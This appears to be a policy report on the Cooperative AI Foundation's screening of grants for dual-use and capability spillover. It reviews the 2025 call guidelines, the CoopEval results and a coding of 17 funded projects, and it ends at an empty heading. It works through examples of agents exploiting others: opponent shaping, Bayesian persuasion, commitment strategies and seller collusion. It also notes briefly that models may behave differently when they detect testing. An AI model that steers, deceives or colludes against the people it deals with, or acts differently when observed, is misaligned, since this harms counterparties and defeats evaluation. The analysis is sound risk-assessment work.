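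The unspent money affects how a risk criterion works. A funder with more good proposals than it can afford can reject a risky one and fund the next on the list, with little loss to its mission. CAIF had no such surplus of proposals in 2024. If it rejected an otherwise excellent proposal because of its risks, the money went unspent, in a year when CAIF considered its low spending a failure. In the example with marks out of five, CAIF could have funded both proposals, so only a minimum mark for risk could have stopped the negotiation project.

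A funder in this position is under some pressure to accept a risky project, or at least accept it with conditions. CAIF was willing to leave money unspent rather than lower its general standard, but it hasn't published the cases that would show whether it was equally firm about risk.

### The reform of December 2024

CAIF hoped to fund more proposals in 2025 without lowering its standards. It went from four rounds a year to two, split applications into two stages, made its own staff responsible for the final recommendations and decided to reject more proposals early. Each change affects how reviewers judge risk and whether they treat similar proposals in the same way, although CAIF didn't present any of them as a reform of the risk criterion.

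Under the new process, applicants first submit a short pre-proposal, and CAIF invites the best of them to write a full one. Reviewers send these applicants comments, and the applicants can reply and revise their proposals before CAIF reassesses them. A reviewer worried about the negotiation predictor can ask who will have access to it and judge the researchers' answer. Few applicants reach this stage, so CAIF can ask them all the same questions about risk.

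The pre-proposal stage is less suitable for judging risk, because CAIF expects to be more tolerant then of certain flaws, including a lack of technical detail. A reader can often recognise a dual-use skill from a short summary. For example, a plan to predict a negotiating partner's reactions is an obvious candidate for misuse. General-capability spillover depends more on the method, which a short summary may barely describe. Reviewers will therefore have to look for it in the full proposal, after they have chosen the project as one of the best. By then they may also have spent weeks helping to improve it, which could make them reluctant to reject it.

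The transfer of decisions to staff should make judgements more consistent, but it could also make the same mistake permanent. CAIF had originally given advisors a central role partly to reduce the bias that can arise when very few people hold the power to decide. An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose CAIF can call on ten experts, and three of them would realise that the record-keeping trick has uses outside negotiation. If CAIF picks two of the ten at random for each round, the chance that at least one of them will spot the trick is

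$$1 - \frac{7}{10}\times\frac{6}{9} \approx 0.53.$$

CAIF would then treat two proposals with the same trick differently about half the time if they came in different rounds. If CAIF picks two people once and keeps them, they will treat both proposals alike, but there is a 47% chance that neither will ever see the problem in any proposal.

One reason CAIF gives for the change is that permanent staff can learn. They can see which projects finish on time and which proposals needed more work, but they will find it much harder to learn about spillover. When CAIF published its first impact report, Tilli (2025) wrote in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many of the funded projects were still running and that it was too early to draw conclusions about their long-term impact. Harm from a published method could take just as long to appear, and it might appear in a company's product with no visible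 link to a CAIF grant. If staff don't learn of such harm, their judgments about risk may become more consistent but not more accurate.

The advisors partly protect against this because they can still make their own recommendations. This only helps with spillover if someone asks them specifically about risk, since an advisor with a list of promising projects will think first about which are the most promising.

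CAIF has become more willing to reject proposals early, reversing its 2024 policy on doubtful cases. It expects to save about 40% of the resources it spends on the early stages while losing very few good proposals, because it thinks exceptional ones are usually easy to identify. It also argues that the number of valuable projects it enables matters more than the number it misses.

That argument addresses the risk of rejecting exceptional projects but not the risk of funding dangerous ones, which may be harder to identify. Soviet censors saw nothing dangerous in Ufimtsev's work on radar and released it. The new policy is probably stricter than the old one on proposals that do look risky, because a vague worry that would once have sent a proposal to the specialists can now get it rejected.

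Quick rejections could also be unfair to honest applicants. Suppose two teams propose the same negotiation predictor, and only one mentions that it could help people bluff. A hurried reader might reject that team and invite the other. To prevent this, CAIF could tell its staff to judge the likely harm of the project itself and to count an open discussion of that harm in the applicant's favour.

CAIF also decided to give rejected applicants much less feedback. In 2024 it had sent detailed comments to many of them, and it found that even discouraging comments often led to another hopeless application. It makes sense to save that effort, but written feedback also records why a proposal was rejected, which helps staff apply the same standard if a similar one arrives a year later. To keep that benefit, they will now need internal notes on risk, because people who remember the reasons may leave.

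In the early-career track, CAIF considers how much a grant would help a promising researcher's career as well as the value of the project. Postdoctoral and similar researchers can apply for up to £100,000 for projects of up to a year. Most of these projects will be small, but a small project can still produce a method that others copy, and a reviewer who wants to help a talented researcher might overlook that risk.

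### Grants to advisors

Cooperative AI is a small field, and many of the people best qualified to advise the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) also want funding for their own research. CAIF allows its advisors, affiliates and contractors to receive grants. It says it will manage conflicts of interest under its own policies, and that external reviewers will play an important role in assessing such applications. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, lists a policy on conflicting interests and one on trustees' conflicts of interest, but gives only their names. It therefore doesn't show, for example, whether an advisor who has applied in the current round must stay out of the whole round or only the discussion of their own application.

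Several people with a formal connection to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) have received its grants. Of the current advisors, Vincent Conitzer received $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jakob Foerster shared a grant of £166,370 at Oxford, according to CAIF. Natasha Jaques shares the grant for research on negotiation. All three grants began before 2024, when CAIF planned to give some of its informal advisors official roles, so CAIF may simply choose advisors from among the researchers it has funded.

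In its accounts for 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation reports that no trustee received pay or any other benefit that year, and that it made no transactions with related parties. This is reassuring about the trustees, but it doesn't settle the question of grants to advisors, because accounting rules wouldn't normally treat an outside advisor as a related party.

External reviewers protect reasonably well against favouritism, since they have less reason to please CAIF's advisors than a colleague on the committee would, but they help less with bias about risk. The external reviewers and advisors who can best judge whether a training method is dangerous often use similar methods themselves, and they may find it harder to get grants if they persuade a funder that the method is too risky. CAIF could reduce this problem by asking at least one person from outside the field, such as a specialist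 in fraud or computer security, to assess the risks of proposals that involve persuasion or threats.

The December reform makes conflicts of interest less serious in one respect, because advisors no longer make the final recommendations. But when an advisor applies for a grant, CAIF's staff now have to judge a proposal from someone who may be reviewing their other decisions.

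## What the 2025 call asks applicants to justify

CAIF's instructions to applicants are part of its screen, because reviewers can only weigh a risk if a proposal gives them enough information about it. The instructions for 2025 were more detailed than before. Pre-proposals were due on 18 January. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice for the university's own researchers, lists eight research areas to choose from. Collusion is one of them, so CAIF evidently sees it as a problem, even though its differential progress principle doesn't mention it.

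### Demands and preferences

Applicants have to explain how their work would benefit society. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Proposal Writing Guidelines* describe the lack of a visible path to impact as one of the most common failings of otherwise well-written proposals. Applicants also have to make clear that the overall effect should be positive, so a project can carry some risk if they can argue that the benefits are larger.

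The same guideline describes differential progress as something the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) wants to fund. CAIF doesn't ask applicants for a separate argument about it, though they would be unwise to leave it out. The wording has also become broader. CAIF's mission statement compares progress on cooperative capabilities with progress on dual-use ones, while the 2025 guideline refers to "differential progress on safe and beneficial AI". The newer wording is vaguer but could cover the record-keeping trick, because a method that makes all AI systems more capable doesn't particularly favour safe ones.

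Finally, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Technical and Methodological Guidelines* require most applicants to justify why their results should apply to advanced agents in complex settings. The foundation admits that nobody can be sure what will matter for systems that don't exist yet, but it marks down work that relies on very restrictive assumptions or on features of current systems that are likely to change.

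| Subject | What applicants have to do | What improves their chances |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Explain the path to impact and why the overall effect should be positive | Benefits on a very large scale |
| Methods | Describe what they would do, how they would train any agents, and how the work compares with earlier work | Testing a hypothesis instead of exploring |
| Setting | Avoid fully cooperative settings and shared rewards | More than two agents |
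| Relevance | Justify why the results should apply to advanced agents | No hand-crafted features or overly complex setups |
| Dual-use skills | Consider downside risks, in one research area | Metrics that separate desirable uses of a skill from undesirable ones |

The middle column leaves some room for exceptions. For example, CAIF says only that it does "not expect to fund" projects in which agents share rewards.

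### No general spillover analysis

The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF's) general guidelines for 2025 don't tell applicants to analyse capabilities spillover or submit a plan for reducing it. Yet under its risk criterion, CAIF wants reviewers to consider whether applicants manage risks appropriately. An applicant who followed only the guidelines could easily leave out the precautions that reviewers are supposed to assess. CAIF does recommend the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions for planning research that includes one about risks, but researchers often take that question to mean the risk that the project won't work.

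The application form may have asked for more than the call did. Applicants submitted it through SurveyMonkey Apply, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) doesn't seem to have put the questions on its public website. The call's list of first-stage requirements doesn't mention an essay on misuse, and it probably would have if one had been compulsory. But the list also leaves out the form's checkbox for the early-career track, so it could have left out a short question about risk too. CAIF could also have raised the subject with the few applicants it invited to write a full proposal.

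The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gives a specific warning in one research area. Its *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents* covers ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate, including opponent-shaping and peer incentivisation. In opponent-shaping, an agent takes account of how other agents learn and tries to steer what they learn. For example, a buyer's agent might reject every opening price above £85 until the seller's agent learns to start lower. In peer incentivisation, agents reward or punish each other directly.

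CAIF warns that progress on either technique may make society worse off, and tells these applicants that considering downside risks is especially important. It won't fund a project if it thinks the project's contribution to those risks outweighs the benefits. This is firmer than its language on shared rewards, but applicants still decide how to analyse the risks.

CAIF would also most like to see techniques that lead to high social welfare if everyone adopts them, that nobody would then gain by switching away from, and that are robust if some agents don't adopt them. The last condition matters most for misuse, but it is ambiguous. If buyers with shaping agents meet sellers without them, "robust" could mean that the sellers still get a fair deal, or only that the buyers don't lose out. An agent that exploits everyone who lacks the technique would meet the condition in the second, weaker sense.

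Another area, *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, has a similar problem but no warning. The Cooperative AI Foundation invites researchers to scale up automated information design to language-model agents. This includes "Bayesian persuasion", which means choosing what information to reveal so that a rational listener does what the speaker wants.

Suppose 30% of a seller's machine parts are good, and a buyer wants a part only if it has at least an even chance of being good. Without a test the buyer buys nothing, and with a perfectly accurate test the buyer takes 30% of the parts. So the seller commits to a test that passes all the good parts and three in seven of the bad ones. The chance that a part is good, given that it passed, is

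$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7\times\frac{3}{7}} = 0.5.$$

This is just enough for the buyer to take every part that passes, which is 60% of them. The seller has doubled its sales without lying, even though the buyer knows exactly how the test works. The same mathematics can help agents reveal enough about themselves to reach an agreement, which is presumably why CAIF wants the research. But the skill seems at least as open to misuse as opponent-shaping, and the only reminder of this for applicants in this area is the general demand for a positive overall effect.

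### Capabilities, propensities and benchmarks

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gives applicants in one of its two high-priority areas a reason to study dual-use spillover. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, it favours metrics that separate desirable uses of a skill from undesirable ones, and asks for rigorous arguments about whether a capability is desirable, either in general or under particular conditions.

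An example shows what such a metric might add. With the same price limits of £80 and £100, suppose half of all negotiations end in a deal, always at £90, so each side gains £5 per negotiation on average. With the predictor, 70% end in a deal, but at £82. The average joint gain rises from £10 to £14, while the seller's average gain falls from £5 to £1.40. Joint gain alone would suggest better cooperation, and the seller's decline would show only if the metric reported each side's gain.

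CAIF's funding principle assumes that beneficial capabilities can advance separately from harmful ones, and CAIF invites applicants to study whether they can. This is reasonable, because a funder can act on an assumption while paying people to test it, provided the results can change its policy. If every way of making agents better at keeping promises improved their ability to carry out threats just as much, CAIF could no longer choose projects by comparing the two kinds of progress. It would have to rely on other questions, such as who could use the results and how soon someone else would get them. CAIF doesn't say in the call what result would lead it to change the principle.

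A smaller item on the same list covers how differences in ability between agents affect cooperation. This bears directly on the hope in Dafoe and colleagues' founding paper that gains in coercive skill will cancel out, which can happen only if both sides improve. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it has since funded an attempt by Sophia Hatz at Uppsala University to measure the capabilities behind coercion.

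The guidance on the other high-priority area, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, has no dual-use clause. There, the Cooperative AI Foundation is more concerned that other agents might exploit a cooperative one, and that a good propensity might not survive further training. A researcher could measure how often an agent offers to split the £20 gain equally, train it further to maximise its profits, and then measure again. If the fair offers disappear, the first measurement is a poor guide to what a company's agent would do after a year of commercial tuning.

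The 2025 call could easily have included a warning here too, since the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) wants to know how training produces spite as well as fairness. CAIF's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* partly address this. Researchers may build deliberately uncooperative agents to test whether an evaluation detects them or an intervention works on them, but they should focus on properties that could plausibly arise in realistic training, which rules out building such agents for their own sake. This restriction doesn't cover what happens to the agents, or the method for making them, after the project.

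The benchmark guidelines require applicants to say whether agents play against copies of themselves or a mixture of partners. This matters because an agent that only meets its own copies may never meet an exploiter. Applicants must also explain why AI progress won't quickly saturate the metric (bring every model close to full marks). CAIF suggests a sliding scale of difficulty.

That is sound advice for a benchmark, but a test that stays hard for years also gives developers a lasting training target. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) wants metrics with a good theoretical justification, but it doesn't ask applicants what skills an agent would gain from training on their benchmark. For work on AI tools that help people cooperate, CAIF's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* also requires applicants to state explicitly what they count as a beneficial outcome. It would make sense to extend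 this rule to benchmarks, because the definition of a good outcome largely determines what developers would train agents to do.

### Shared rewards and scalable results

One of the technical rules probably reduces general-capability spillover by excluding much of the research on how agents can work well as a team. Another probably increases it by favouring results that apply to the most advanced systems.

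CAIF doesn't expect to fund projects in which agents share rewards, and it is unlikely to fund training on joint welfare. It wants techniques that work on agents pursuing their own goals, because in the real world nobody will control how every agent is designed. Although this argument is about realism, the rule also benefits safety by steering funding away from some research that would advance general capabilities. For example, research on ten agents dividing up the work of writing a program normally gives them all the same goal. An AI company could sell the result immediately, and better teamwork would make its systems more capable at a wide range of tasks.

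The safety benefit has limits. A researcher could study the same way of dividing up work while giving each agent its own reward, and the method would be just as useful to the company. The remaining projects are also about agents with conflicting interests, so the rule probably reduces general-capability spillover but increases dual-use spillover among the projects CAIF funds.

The demand for relevance to advanced agents is harder to assess. Proposals that use multi-agent reinforcement learning have often failed because reviewers doubted that the results would generalise or scale. Applicants who train models from scratch must explain why they aren't starting from pre-trained ones. CAIF doesn't require language models, but these rules give researchers good reasons to choose them. Developers can copy what worked in an experiment more easily when it closely resembles a commercial system.

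One argument for the rule is that research that never applies to real systems does no good. A charity that funded only toy experiments would cause very little spillover, but it would also have very little impact. Research can also be relevant to advanced agents without making them more capable. For example, a test of whether agents keep their promises can work on every new model without improving any of them.

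What matters is whether the harmful part of a project carries over more easily than the beneficial part. Let $B$ be the benefit if the cooperative result carries over to advanced agents, and $H$ the harm if the underlying method does. If these happen with probabilities $p_B$ and $p_H$, the expected net effect is

$$N = p_B B - p_H H.$$

Suppose $B$ is 100 and $H$ is 60, in any unit. A toy version of the project might have a $p_B$ of 0.1 and a $p_H$ of 0.05, for a net benefit of 7. A more realistic version raises $p_B$ to 0.5. If $p_H$ also rises to 0.5, the net benefit is 20, and CAIF was right to insist on realism. But if $p_H$ rises to 0.9, the project does a net harm of 4.

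The last case is plausible, because the record-keeping trick might help any agent that has to follow a long conversation, while the finding that it leads to fairer prices might hold only for machine parts. CAIF requires applicants to argue that $p_B$ is high but doesn't ask them about $p_H$. $p_H$ hardly matters for a project that only measures existing agents, because there may be no new method to copy, but it could determine whether a grant to develop a training method does more good than harm.

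### One pre-proposal, written twice

Suppose the negotiation researchers apply in the capabilities area. They plan to have language-model agents bargain over machine parts, with only half the agents given the predictor, and they have two pages to justify the plan.

In a weak version, the applicants argue that better negotiating agents will make markets more efficient. A reviewer would wonder why a charity should pay for something that a software company would sell. In the strong version, the applicants name who would use the test and for what decision. Regulators and large buyers could run it before they allow a negotiating agent to deal with the public. The applicants also explain that they chose to study price haggling, which isn't an important problem in itself, because they can set both sides' price limits. They therefore know in every negotiation whether a deal was possible and who got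 most of the gain.

In the weak version, the applicants address the overall effect with one sentence about how cooperation benefits everyone and a promise to follow the university's ethics rules. In the strong version, the team acknowledges that a buyer could use the predictor to decide when to invent a rival offer. The team will count false claims and report sellers' gains separately from buyers'. If sellers are worse off on average than without the predictor, the team will report that as a failure, even if the agents make many more deals.

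An applicant can make a stronger case for differential progress by designing an experiment that could show the opposite than by repeating CAIF's phrase. In this project, one group of agents would get a predictor that estimates reactions only to honest offers, while another would get the full predictor. If the limited predictor produces most of the extra deals and few of the bluffs, the useful skill is at least partly separable from the harmful one. If it produces hardly any extra deals, the benefit depends on the part that people can misuse.

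The argument about advanced agents also needs evidence. Language models are improving quickly, but that doesn't show that the result will hold for better models. The team could run the experiment on three models of clearly different ability and check whether the honest version keeps its advantage in the stronger ones. It could also add rival buyers and sellers, since CAIF prefers problems with more than two agents.

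The strong version should add two sentences on general-capability spillover, even though the guidelines don't call for them. The team could commit to using existing models without further training, and to consulting CAIF before publishing any technique that is also useful outside bargaining. These commitments would give a reviewer something specific to question.

Even with the strong version, anyone with the code for the honest predictor could remove the restriction in an afternoon. The experiment could show that the two skills can be separated in a laboratory, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster from recombining them.

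### Evidence on separating the skills

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli, then the foundation's associate director for research and grants, argues for studying skills and tendencies one at a time. She thinks another Prisoner's Dilemma experiment is unlikely to help much. Such games are too simple to predict behaviour in complex settings, they probably appear in models' training data, and small changes in wording can alter what a model does. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

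Her most interesting objection is that current agents aren't very strategic. An agent that can't work out that defecting would benefit it may cooperate by mistake, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it is safe. A more capable successor might then defect.

Tilli therefore recommends studying both how a given property affects what happens between agents and how much of that property an agent has. As an example of an effect, she cites an experiment in which agents that considered "what if everybody does that?" achieved more sustainable outcomes. Her list of 27 properties grew out of a workshop at a 2025 retreat. It groups credibility and trustworthiness with persuasiveness, coerciveness and deception, and she doesn't claim that any of the 27 is good or bad in itself.

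This would make the research CAIF wants more precise, but measuring two properties separately doesn't make it possible to develop one without the other. Tilli notes that many of the properties overlap. For example, credible communication depends heavily on the ability to model the other agent, which also helps with deception. If a project improves this ability, separate scores will show the gains in both communication and deception but won't prevent them.

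*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tests changes to the rules of the interaction instead of to the agents. CAIF helped fund the research, and co-author Vincent Conitzer is a CAIF advisor. The team tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier, in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. The team instructed each model to maximise its own points, so the study fits CAIF's preference for self-interested agents.

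In the team's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator nothing. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds. The game lasts five rounds on average, so steady cooperators expect 10 points each. A player who defects at once, and meets only defection afterwards, expects 7.
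- With reputation, players change partners every round but can see what a new partner did before. A fuller version also includes information about the partner's earlier partners.
- With mediation, players can let a third party choose for them, under a plan that everyone knows in advance.
- With a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is always better.

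The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The researchers also proved that every mechanism except the simpler form of reputation can sustain full cooperation among rational players in a demanding sense, provided that repeated games have a high enough chance of further rounds. The simpler form can do so in a weaker sense. Universal defection also remains stable, so bad outcomes are still possible.

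Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps. The team couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection for high earners |
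|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These results are encouraging for CAIF's principle because cooperation rose without any training that made the models more capable. Competition also helped when a mechanism was in place, but made things slightly worse without one. However, the team used very simple games and suspects that the models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because their training data contained so much about it. This is one of Tilli's objections, though she accepts such games for testing specific hypotheses. The comparison between mechanisms is therefore more informative than the scores.

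Earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. *CoopEval* says in its lay summary that "smarter AI models tend to behave more selfishly", but its data support a narrower claim. Without a mechanism, all five of the newer models defected almost all the time, including two that aren't reasoning models. One of those two, Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off, did about as well overall as the same model with reasoning. The only exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time, though much less in the public goods game. *CoopEval* speculates that developers now train all models on written-out reasoning, whether or not they sell them as reasoning models.

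"Selfishly" is also a strong word for models that were told to maximise their own points. GPT-4o's cooperation looks more like the incompetence that Tilli warns about than kindness. In some cases it recognised that one action was always better but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". It also performed worst with repetition, mediation and contracts, where cooperating was in its own interest.

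For CAIF, this means that agents' ability to cooperate when it benefits them may be closely tied to their general competence. If so, a project that makes agents better at using contracts could also make them better at other strategic tasks, and it would be hard to advance the cooperative skill alone. The evidence is suggestive at best, since it covers only six models. Work on the contracts and mediators themselves looks safer in this respect, because it can help agents cooperate without making them more capable.

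But it doesn't remove dual-use spillover. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned an average of 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. No outcome in these games gives the players more in total than full cooperation, so the extra came from the other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues found "overly nice" at times, earned only 0.56. Contracts can also harm people outside the game. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion, and two sellers could use the same kind of contract to fine whichever of them cuts its price first.

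## Whether the grants of 2021 to 2025 show the screen at work

The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF's) instructions leave a lot to its reviewers' judgement, and the best public evidence of that judgement is the list of projects it has funded. CAIF had published summaries of 12 grants by December 2024. In July 2025 it added five and said it had yet to publish four more from that year. It hadn't posted another list on its blog by September 2026, but it had changed the date on the older list to 20 April 2026 and may have revised that page. The counts below apply to the 2024 and 2025 versions.

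Besides these 17 research grants, CAIF funds PhD students. CAIF's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* also describes its support for two outside programmes, PIBBSS and MATS.

### What the 17 projects do

The coding in the table is this report's own and relies on CAIF's summaries, most of which are a single paragraph. Each project's main activity is measuring a skill or tendency, explaining how something works, or building a method or tool. "Wider use" means the project would produce a training method or training environment for agents that a developer might use for other tasks. A yes marks a possible route for spillover but isn't evidence that any occurred. "Harm" means CAIF mentions dual use or harm that AI agents might do.

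| Recipient and subject | Amount | Years | Main activity | Wider use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer, game theory laboratory | $500,000 | 2021–25 | Explain | No | Yes |
| Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, multi-agent learning | £166,370 | 2021–23 | Build | Yes | No |
| Hadfield-Menell, Melting Pot contest | $134,175 | 2023–24 | Measure | Yes | No |
| Khan, opponent shaping | £10,000 | 2023 | Build | Yes | No |
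| Halpern, intentions | $123,682 | 2023–25 | Explain | No | No |
| Barfuss, spontaneous cooperation | €172,000 | 2023–25 | Explain | No | No |
| Jaques and Levine, negotiation | $450,000 | 2023–25 | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Gerstgrasser and Parkes, commitment | $140,000 | 2024 | Build | Yes | No |
| Procaccia, combining preferences | $233,264 | 2024–25 | Build | No | No |
| Gerstenberg and Sadigh, judgements of helping | $500,000 | 2024–25 | Explain | No | No |
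| Chakraborty and Wellman, cooperation metrics | $347,424 | 2024–26 | Measure | No | No |
| Kleiman-Weiner, emergence of norms | $293,574 | 2024–26 | Explain | Yes | No |
| Vinitsky, adapting to new teams | $150,974 | 2024–25 | Build | Yes | No |
| Doshi-Velez, humanitarian negotiation | $213,707 | 2024–27 | Build | No | No |
| Taylor, spite and similar goals | £74,344 | 2025–26 | Explain | No | Yes |
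| Hatz, coercive capabilities | SEK 639,830 | 2025–26 | Measure | No | Yes |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, risks to peace | SEK 373,000 | 2025 | Explain | No | Yes |

The counts are as follows.

| Main activity | Grants | Possible wider use | Harm or dual use mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Explain | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Build | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 7 | 5 |

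CAIF has mostly funded work that measures and explains things rather than builds them, as one would hope from a funder worried about spillover. Building accounts for six of the 17 grants and 24% of the roughly $3.1 million that CAIF awarded in dollars.

But CAIF doesn't mention harm in any of its six summaries of building projects, although four of those projects could have a wider use. It describes capabilities as dual-use in only one of the 17 summaries, and it never says that a project it funds might do harm. A funder has little reason to advertise such doubts, so reviewers may well have discussed risks that CAIF left out of the announcement.

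Another reader could code several grants differently. Ariel Procaccia's methods for combining a group's preferences count here as having no wider use, because they help decide what an agent should do and don't make it better at doing it. Finale Doshi-Velez wants to help aid workers form coalitions in a crisis, but a tool that predicts who will join a coalition could interest many other people. CAIF says Eugene Vinitsky's project will test robustness to exploitative strategies, which could count as a mention of harm.

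One of the building projects has a dual use that CAIF doesn't discuss. At Harvard, Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes were to develop better ways of learning Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits to a strategy and everyone else responds as best they can. CAIF has in mind a leader who wants to promote cooperation among the others. But suppose the leader is a seller's agent that can commit to refusing any offer below £99 for the machine part, with price limits of £80 and £100 as before. The buyer's best response is to pay £99, which gives the seller £19 of the £20 joint gain. An algorithm that searches for the leader's most profitable commitment will find this one.

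### Which review process approved them

The table gives the years in which the projects ran, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) may have approved some of them much earlier. CAIF reports awarding £1,811,577 in 2023, to universities including Harvard, Stanford, Cornell and Bonn. The only Stanford project listed began in 2024, so CAIF must have approved it in 2023.

CAIF opened the first call under its revised process at the end of 2023. At least nine of the 17 grants came before that: the seven that began by 2023, the Stanford grant and at least one at Harvard. CAIF may have considered the risks of those grants too, but at most eight of the 17 can show how reviewers applied the criteria in the open calls.

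The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) gives the total value of the three grants from the 2024 rounds but doesn't name them, so outsiders can match only a few grants to the rules in force when CAIF approved them.

### From grants to papers

The natural way to look for spillover is to find the papers that came out of a grant and check whether developers used their methods. Matching papers to grants is hard, because researchers usually thank a funder without naming the grant, and they often thank several funders at once.

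CAIF's summary of Vincent Conitzer's grant, for example, promises foundational work on decision theory and game theory. Conitzer and his colleagues have since also run experiments on language models, including the comparison of contracts and other mechanisms in *CoopEval*. He and Emanuel Tewolde also thank CAIF in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on whether language models cooperate more when they receive signals that they are similar. They thank it again, with Jiayuan Liu, in *Coopshift* (2026). *Coopshift* is about post-training, the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text, and includes a comparison of models that can see the record of earlier rounds with models that can't.

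These papers study the behaviour of existing models, which carries little risk of general-capability spillover. But if the finding about similarity also holds in markets, two competing sellers whose agents run on the same model might find it easier to keep prices high. In 2021, a reviewer of a proposal about the foundations of game theory could hardly have anticipated that.

It is also unclear whether the 2021 grant paid for any of this work. CAIF gives 2025 as the grant's final year, and the papers came out in 2026. Conitzer and his co-authors also thank Macroscopic Ventures and a fund set up by the investor Jaan Tallinn. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker also acknowledge CAIF's PhD fellowship, and two of their colleagues acknowledge a summer fellowship in cooperative AI.

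Neither CAIF's summaries nor these acknowledgements connect a funded method to the training of a general-purpose agent. A proper check would require reading the papers of every laboratory on the list and looking for their methods in commercial systems, whose developers often don't disclose such details.

### General support for Jakob Foerster's Oxford laboratory

In 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) helped Jakob Foerster set up a laboratory at Oxford by paying for its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. The laboratory works on multi-agent machine learning, especially agents that account for how others learn and may try to influence that learning. CAIF says the grant helped the laboratory grow faster.

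A funder can't screen a new laboratory's projects one by one, because the researchers haven't thought of most of them yet. It can only judge the people and their general direction. If the money brings all of the laboratory's work forward by a year, the useful and harmful results both arrive a year earlier. As in the earlier example where both skills would have arrived together, the length of the wait then affects the size of the net effect, but not whether it is good or bad. A funder that gives general support is therefore betting that the laboratory's work will do more good than harm overall, and it can contribute to differential progress only through its choice of laboratory.

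CAIF should not get credit or blame for everything the laboratory has published since. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which Foerster co-wrote, is close to CAIF's interests, but its acknowledgements list Toshiba, J.P. Morgan Chase and British and Canadian research funders, among others, and not CAIF. The grant may still have mattered indirectly, since having a postdoc helps a laboratory attract students and further money. But a laboratory with that many supporters would probably have grown anyway, so CAIF's share of the benefits and harms is likely to be modest.

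### Opponent shaping

Akbir Khan, at University College London, received £10,000 in 2023 to test existing opponent-shaping methods with new learners in new environments and extend them to more complex games. CAIF's summary presents the technique as a way to avoid outcomes that are bad for everyone. Shaping can avoid such outcomes and still be very unfair.

This example again uses the Prisoner's Dilemma from *CoopEval*. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. One player is a simple learner that keeps whatever strategy earns it the most. The other is a shaper, which always defects after the learner defects and cooperates with probability $p$ after the learner cooperates.

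Over many rounds, a learner that always defects gets 1 point a round. If it always cooperates, it gets 2 points whenever the shaper cooperates too and nothing otherwise, an average of $2p$. It will therefore learn to cooperate as long as $p$ is above one half. The shaper's own average is then

$$2p + 3(1-p) = 3 - p.$$

| Shaper's strategy | Learner's points | Shaper's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
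| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always return cooperation ($p = 1$) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Return it 60% of the time ($p = 0.6$) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The strategy in the last row avoids the collectively bad outcome and makes the learner slightly better off, but the shaper takes seven-eighths of the gain. A shaper that cares only about its own points prefers this strategy to the fair one, and would do even better with a $p$ closer to one half. A learner that can also shape might refuse to be exploited, so the outcome depends heavily on whether both sides can shape.

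The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) knew that the technique is powerful, having published a blog post called *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* in October 2022. It warned applicants about the downside risks of this kind of research only in its 2025 call, after Khan's project had finished. Research on the technique could also help people recognise when an agent is steering them, and £10,000 doesn't buy much progress towards either steering or recognising it.

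General-capability spillover seems less of a concern here, because shaping is useless to an agent that works alone. Spillover might have come from other research that CAIF mentions in the same summary, a version of the Melting Pot test scenarios that needs much less computing power. This version lets researchers train many more agents on the same budget, for any purpose. However, CAIF describes this work as related but independent, so the grant may not have funded it.

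### The Melting Pot contest

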